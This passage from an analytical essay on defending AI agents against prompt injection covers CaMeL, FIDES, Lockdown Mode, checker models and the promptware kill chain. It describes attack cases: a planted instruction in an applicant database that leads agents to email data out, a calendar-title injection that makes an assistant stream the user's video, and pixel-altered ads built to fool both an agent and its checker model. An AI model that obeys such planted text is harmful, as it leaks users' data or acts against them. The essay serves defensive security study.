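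Real attempts are not independent. If they were, Opus 5's 0.2% would grow to about 3% within 15 attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.1% to about 38%, well above what Anthropic measured. Probably some scenarios are easy to break while others resist repeated attempts, so further tries add less than the formula predicts. An attacker who learns from failure has the opposite effect, because later attempts become more likely to succeed. The 63% therefore illustrates scale and is not a forecast. It also covers only the times an agent reads hostile text, which may be a small part of what it reads.

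A system can also remain vulnerable after a long run of failed attacks. Willison describes a challenge in which about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, by email, to extract a secret from an assistant running Opus 4.6, and nobody succeeded. Even if those attempts had been independent and typical, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.05%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts would be 39%. Willison took the result as a sign of real progress, but still advised against using such a system where an injection could do irreversible damage.

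### Trusting trust and second opinions

If one model is unreliable, a developer might ask another to check it. Raghavan and Schneier's comparison with Ken Thompson's altered compiler is relevant to whether this can work. Thompson argued that a programmer could inspect every line of the compiler's source code and miss the flaw, because it exists only in the working compiler.

The computer scientist David A. Wheeler published a reply in 2005 and developed it in a 2009 doctoral thesis. Someone who doubts compiler A takes A's source code and compiles it with an unrelated compiler, B. This produces a new version of A, which contains different machine code but should behave the same way. The tester then uses the new version to compile A's source code again. If nobody has tampered with A, the output should match the original A bit for bit, so a mismatch suggests tampering. Compiler B can have faults,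 as long as it does not contain the same hidden flaw.

A separately trained model could serve as compiler B by inspecting what an agent reads or proposes to do. The comparison would be much less exact, because two sound models may reasonably interpret the same email differently. The models may also share weaknesses. If the agent and its checker each miss 1% of attacks, 0.01% get past both when their failures are independent, but 1% do when they miss the same attacks.

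There is evidence of shared weaknesses. In Shilov and colleagues' tests, an attacker trained only against OpenAI models succeeded 76% of the time against Meta's undefended Llama-3.3-70B. It never succeeded against Llama with SecAlign or the gates, so attacks do not always transfer. Ye and colleagues found the same reliance on style in models from three developers. Nasr and colleagues got past detectors and the models behind them at the same time, even when they combined several guards. However, their automated attacks could use the detectors' verdicts as feedback.

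A second model to check the first is probably worth having, but a developer can't just multiply their failure rates to get a combined rate. The premise about corrupted checkers applies best to a model that checks itself, and does not cover rules that ordinary code enforces, as in CaMeL and other system-level defences.

### Context and judgement

Perfect separation of instructions from data would not stop every attack. A stranger's email might falsely state that a hotel has changed its bank details. The email contains no instruction, so an agent that never followed instructions found in data could still act on it and pay the wrong account.

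Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that separating instructions from data cannot detect attacks that manipulate context in this way. They use contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting. They suggest that an attacker can construct a context in which any blocked flow looks legitimate, and that a defender who tightens the norms will block flows that really are legitimate. This is a more careful version of the essay's immune-system comparison. The argument does not establish how often attacks will succeed, and it seems weaker where the defender can check a claim through a channel the attacker does not control, such as by phoning the hotel.

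Raghavan and Schneier wrote about context in January 2026, in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*. They imagine a customer at a drive-through restaurant who orders a burger and then asks for the contents of the cash drawer. The worker refuses because instinct, social experience and job training help them judge who is asking and what is normal there. A worker who senses something is wrong can also stop and ask a manager. Raghavan and Schneier argue that language models reduce these layers of context to similarities between texts, and tend to answer when they should express doubt.

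Schneier and Raghavan concede that people fall for manipulation too. One caller who posed as a police officer persuaded restaurant managers to strip-search employees. The two writers also regard models' overconfidence and eagerness to please as results of training choices, which developers could presumably change.

Schneier and Raghavan have changed their wording on whether the whole problem can be solved. In the 2025 essay, they wrote that it "might be unsolvable". In the January essay, they called prompt injection "an unsolvable problem", but in the next paragraph they wrote "We honestly don't know" whether a model can be immune when trusted commands and untrusted inputs share one channel. In July, Schneier wrote that prevention is impossible in the general case, but that developers were getting much better at blocking specific cases. A reader replied that the paper he had cited was about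 jailbreaks and did not prove the general claim, and that other architectures seemed possible. "We honestly don't know" fits the evidence best, because work on built-in separation suggests that the single channel is partly a design choice, but nobody has yet built a model that resists every attack.

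## Fast, smart or secure: the trade-off and designs built for integrity

Raghavan and Schneier conclude from these weaknesses that an agent can have only two of three qualities at once, being fast, smart or secure. They call this the agentic AI security trilemma. A fast, smart agent acts on inputs that nobody has verified. A smart, secure agent needs somebody to check everything, which is slow "because AI itself can't be used for this". A secure, fast agent has to run on a model with deliberately limited capabilities.

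In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, Schneier and Raghavan recommend that a drive-through restaurant choose fast and secure. The restaurant should train its order-taking agent narrowly on language about food, and the agent should pass anything else to a manager. They also soften their earlier general claim, saying that people "probably" face a trilemma.

The argument needs three premises, of which Schneier and Raghavan state only the second. First, checking an input must require judgement, because otherwise ordinary software could do it in milliseconds. Second, AI must be unfit to supply that judgement. Third, people must be able to supply it, however slowly, because otherwise even a slow agent couldn't be both smart and secure. The drive-through example also depends on people, since the manager has to recognise a bad request when the agent passes it on.

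### People and machines as checkers

Anthropic tested the last two premises in 2026. Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to rely mainly on users to approve risky commands one at a time. In "auto mode", an automatic checker instead reviews each tool call and blocks those that look destructive or send data outside. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, whereas the checker would have blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

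The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes and only 3% of individual requests, which may suggest that people pay more attention to larger and rarer questions. But users can also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to danger.

Requiring approval from both the testers and the checker would have raised the share caught only from 89% to 89.6%, because testers refused just six of the 116 commands that the checker missed. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the checker's, they would have refused about 16.

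The company was testing its own product, and the testers were not risking their own files. The experiment also covered only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the checker would have blocked safe ones. And a real attacker would try to make a command look harmless.

Anthropic also commissioned an outside test of prompt injection, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running auto mode. The testers had tuned these attacks against an older model, and the newer ones resisted almost all of them even without the checker, so the result is weak evidence about the checker. The comparison is clearer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with OpenAI's own automatic reviewer.

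Willison (2026) agreed that auto mode was better than constantly asking people for approval, but noted that it missed 11% of dangerous commands and wanted more independent confirmation. Later that month, Willison (2026) reported that a researcher had found a way around auto mode.

This evidence weakens the premise about people more than the premise about AI. An automatic checker did the same job faster and much better than a tired person. It still missed too much to make an agent secure by itself, so Raghavan and Schneier are right that it provides no guarantee. But their smart and secure agent isn't secure either if its security depends on someone approving hundreds of commands.

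### What Schneier means by integrity

Schneier's longer-term answer is to design systems around integrity. He uses the word broadly enough to include accidents, such as the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed Windows computers around the world in July 2024. Schneier on Security's *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity* divides integrity into four areas:

- Input integrity concerns the quality and authenticity of data entering a system. Prompt injection violates it, as did the faulty sensor data that led the Boeing 737 MAX's software to push the aircraft's nose down.
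- Processing integrity means turning inputs into outputs correctly. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one program calculated thrust in pound-seconds and another expected newton-seconds.
- Storage integrity means that data stays correct while a system stores or transmits it. In 2023, a corrupted database file forced US aviation authorities to halt departing flights.
- Contextual integrity, as in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument, means respecting the norms of a setting. A smart speaker that turns family conversations into advertising profiles violates those norms, however accurately it records them.

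SC Media's *RSAC 2026* (2026) reports the measures Schneier listed at the RSAC security conference in March. He said designers should authenticate sources, validate data, use fine-grained access controls and give each component only the privileges it needs. They should also keep inventories of the components in their software, build interfaces that help people judge integrity, and strictly separate content from commands in AI systems.

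Most of this is established security practice. The hard part is separating content from commands, for the same reasons that prompt injection is possible. The article on Schneier's blog still says that the tools for building systems with integrity already exist. In their essay, Schneier and Raghavan ask, "how do you checksum a thought?" The two positions are compatible if existing tools can verify the integrity of data but not the integrity of an agent's interpretation of it, which the essay calls semantic integrity.

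### CaMeL separates planning from reading

Some designers have built the separation outside the model. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind released in 2025, develops an idea that Willison proposed in 2023. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain its workings. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice that a printing firm has emailed:

1. A privileged model sees the user's request and a description of the available tools, but not the email. It writes a short program to find the email, extract the amount and account number, and make one payment.
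2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs information from the email, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools. This model returns an amount and an account number, and the interpreter stores them without showing them to the privileged model.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and the people who may read it. Anything it calculates from those values inherits their tags.
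5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code inspects the tags and allows or refuses the call.

Raghavan and Schneier object that using separate models doubles the attack surface. An attacker can fool CaMeL's quarantined model, but that model can only return a wrong value, not add a step to the program. In April, Schneier (2025) wrote in *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* that CaMeL seemed "like an important advance", but he and Raghavan don't mention it in their essay from that October.

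CaMeL makes agents less useful, though by how much depends on the model and the task. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested it with five models on professional tasks that a lead agent divides among four others. The share of tasks completed fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The tests used no CaMeL policies, so these losses come only from separating planning from reading.

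Enforcing policies reduces performance more. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its performance on a set of banking tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks.

CaMeL also processes more text. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with the older model GPT-4o, CaMeL used 2.82 times as much input and 2.73 times as much output on the median task as an agent with no defence. *ToolFence* (2026) attributes CaMeL's extra running time to writing the program, rewriting it after errors and calling the quarantined model.

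CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues planted an instruction in a database of job applicants, directing agents to email the data to an outside address. They then asked a lead agent to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague on Slack. The lead agent included the database text in its request to a notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent the email. All three agents were running CaMeL. The researchers fixed this by making agents pass instructions and data through separate channels, which lowered task completion by a further 3.2 points. On a second benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent and never with the fix.

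Ordinary code can contain mistakes too. Garby and colleagues describe a program that changes a variable only if a secret has a certain value. When the program skips the change, the variable still reveals something about the secret, but CaMeL doesn't tag the variable. They built an alternative with computer-checked proofs of its security properties. It resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on banking tasks and completed about as many ordinary tasks as CaMeL did when run without policy checks.

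### FIDES and Lockdown Mode

Microsoft's FIDES lets the planning model choose one step at a time instead of writing the whole program in advance. It labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025). Ordinary code enforces these labels, an approach called information-flow control. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who could read both may read it.

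When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. If the next step depends on the contents, the planning model can query a quarantined model about them and restrict the answer to a fixed format, such as yes or no. A policy may allow the planning model to act on such an answer, because one word leaves little room for an attacker's instructions. The planning model can also read the variable's full contents, but its context then becomes untrusted, and the policy blocks consequential actions such as payments.

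Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

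Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against the ordinary agent. With checks on, none succeeded against either the ordinary agent or FIDES. Across the four groups, the checks cut the ordinary agent's average completion rate from 84% to 42%, while FIDES scored 8 percentage points higher with checks on. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks doubled to 16 points.

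This and the smaller losses that Peters-Gill and colleagues found for the strongest models suggest that the trilemma is partly wrong about intelligence. More capable models work better within security restrictions, so greater intelligence can reduce the losses that security causes.

The restrictions also depend on someone writing the right policy. In *Only What You've Signed Up For*, Cardei, Pinto and colleagues (2026) built a different kind of policy enforcement that reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks to zero, but only when the policy was accurate.

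OpenAI offers a blunter trade-off in ChatGPT with Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that restricts web browsing to stored copies of pages and turns off deep research, agent mode and file downloads. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the setting for organisations in February, and the company extended it to personal accounts in June. It is meant to stop an injection from sending private data to an attacker. OpenAI warns on its help page, *Lockdown Mode*, that hostile instructions in a stored page or an uploaded file can still cause a wrong answer, so the setting protects confidentiality much more than integrity.

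Lockdown Mode resembles the trilemma's fast and secure pair, but "smart" in the trilemma seems to cover both how well an agent reasons and how much it can access. OpenAI limits only the access, by restricting the model's tools.

### Is the invoice true?

Suppose the email about the printing firm's invoice contains a hidden instruction for the agent to send another 2,000 euros to a different account. CaMeL stops this attack because the privileged model wrote a program with only one payment before anyone opened the email, and nothing in the email can add a second.

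The attacker might instead try to make the quarantined model return the wrong account number for the one planned payment. A policy can stop this too, such as Nikolaou and colleagues' example of a rule that forbids a payment if the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. But this rule would also block payment of the genuine invoice, because its amount and account number come from an email too. Costa and colleagues saw the same effect in their banking tests, where FIDES refused, as they had intended, many tasks that involved reading a file and following its instructions.

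The user could approve the payment personally, but that again relies on the tired human reviewer. It would be better for the program to take the account number from the company's own list of suppliers and the amount from its order records. Ordinary code can then compare these with the invoice and refuse to pay if they differ. This is an old kind of integrity measure, and at RSAC Schneier cited double-entry bookkeeping as another.

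Now suppose the invoice contains no hidden instruction and gives the supplier's real account number, but charges for 500 brochures when the supplier delivered 300. The quarantined model reads it correctly. If the order was also for 500, the amounts match and the agent pays. CaMeL's tags record where the figure came from and who may see it, but not whether it is true. A delivery record would expose the false charge if someone counted the brochures and entered the right number. An invoice for a consultant's "strategic advice" may have no such record to check against, so somebody has to judge whether the work was worth paying for.

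Raghavan and Schneier call this gap semantic integrity. Comparing records can narrow it, often quickly and without AI, so their premise that checking needs judgement holds only for what the records don't cover.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen have a similar problem. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents. The adapted agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could not add steps to the agent's plan, but could put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan already included dealing with cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site.

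### Reliable systems from unreliable parts

Raghavan and Schneier argue that agents need integrity because "we can't build reliable systems on unreliable foundations". A reader replied on Schneier's blog that people are unreliable too, yet hospitals and shops mostly work. A more exact counterexample from engineering is the mathematician John von Neumann's method for building a reliable computing machine from parts that sometimes fail, which he presented in lectures in 1952 and published in 1956.

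Von Neumann's basic method was to use several copies of a part and take the majority's answer. If three copies each have an independent chance *p* of being wrong, the chance that at least two are wrong is 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³. When *p* is 10%, this is 2.8%. Because the part that takes the vote can also fail, he carried each signal on a bundle of lines and repeated the voting throughout the machine. The method works only if each part fails rarely enough and the failures are sufficiently independent. If all three copies always fail together, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, the same as a single copy.

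Assuming that errors occur independently is reasonable for many hardware faults. An audience member at Schneier's RSAC talk mentioned mainframes that run each instruction two or three times at once to catch errors. But running the same model three times on the same hostile email may produce the same mistake three times. Unlike a random fault, an attacker can also look for text that fools every copy. In Anthropic's experiment, even the testers and the automatic checker, though very different, tended to miss the same commands.

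Foerster and colleagues tried using a second, independent model to check the first model's description of the screen. They then altered the pixels of an advertisement so that the first model gave a plausible explanation for clicking in the wrong place, one meant to pass the second model's check.

CaMeL limits the damage an unreliable model can do, rather than making the model more reliable. The interpreter, not the quarantined model, guarantees that an email cannot add a second payment. The essay's claim about unreliable foundations is therefore wrong as a general rule, but it is a fair warning about any system that relies on a model's judgement without an independent check.

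Schneier's own account of the internet in *The Age of Integrity* (Schneier on Security) is also less pessimistic. He describes the early internet as an attempt to build an available network from parts that would sometimes be unavailable. He then asks whether anyone can build a network with integrity "in a world of integrity failures", and says the answer isn't obvious either way.

### Planning for a successful injection

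*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, February 2026) gives a more practical answer. It treats prompt injection as the start of a longer attack, which it calls promptware and divides into seven stages. Hostile text enters the model's context (initial access) and bypasses its safety training (privilege escalation). It then makes the model reveal what tools and data it can use (reconnaissance), and is saved in the agent's memory or in a document the agent will read again (persistence). The agent may fetch new instructions from the internet (command and control) and spread the attack to other users or systems (lateral movement). The last stage is the theft, fraud or other harm the attacker wanted.

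In one demonstration, researchers hid a prompt in the title of a Google Calendar invitation. When the user asked about upcoming meetings, Google's assistant read the title and later opened Zoom, which streamed video of the user without their knowledge. This attack skipped the reconnaissance and command-and-control stages, so an attacker doesn't need every stage.

Schneier and colleagues advise defenders to assume the first stage will succeed and block the later ones. Lockdown Mode does this by limiting how data can leave, and a separate build cache would have done it for Cline. These measures don't require a model that can resist every injection, and a designer can add them one at a time.

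The company could clear the invoice-paying agent's memory after each invoice, keep the agent away from other systems, cap the size of each payment and wait a day before paying a new account. Only the cap would limit the loss from the false bill for 500 brochures. The agent already has permission to pay the printing firm, so the attacker doesn't need to escalate privileges, persist or spread.
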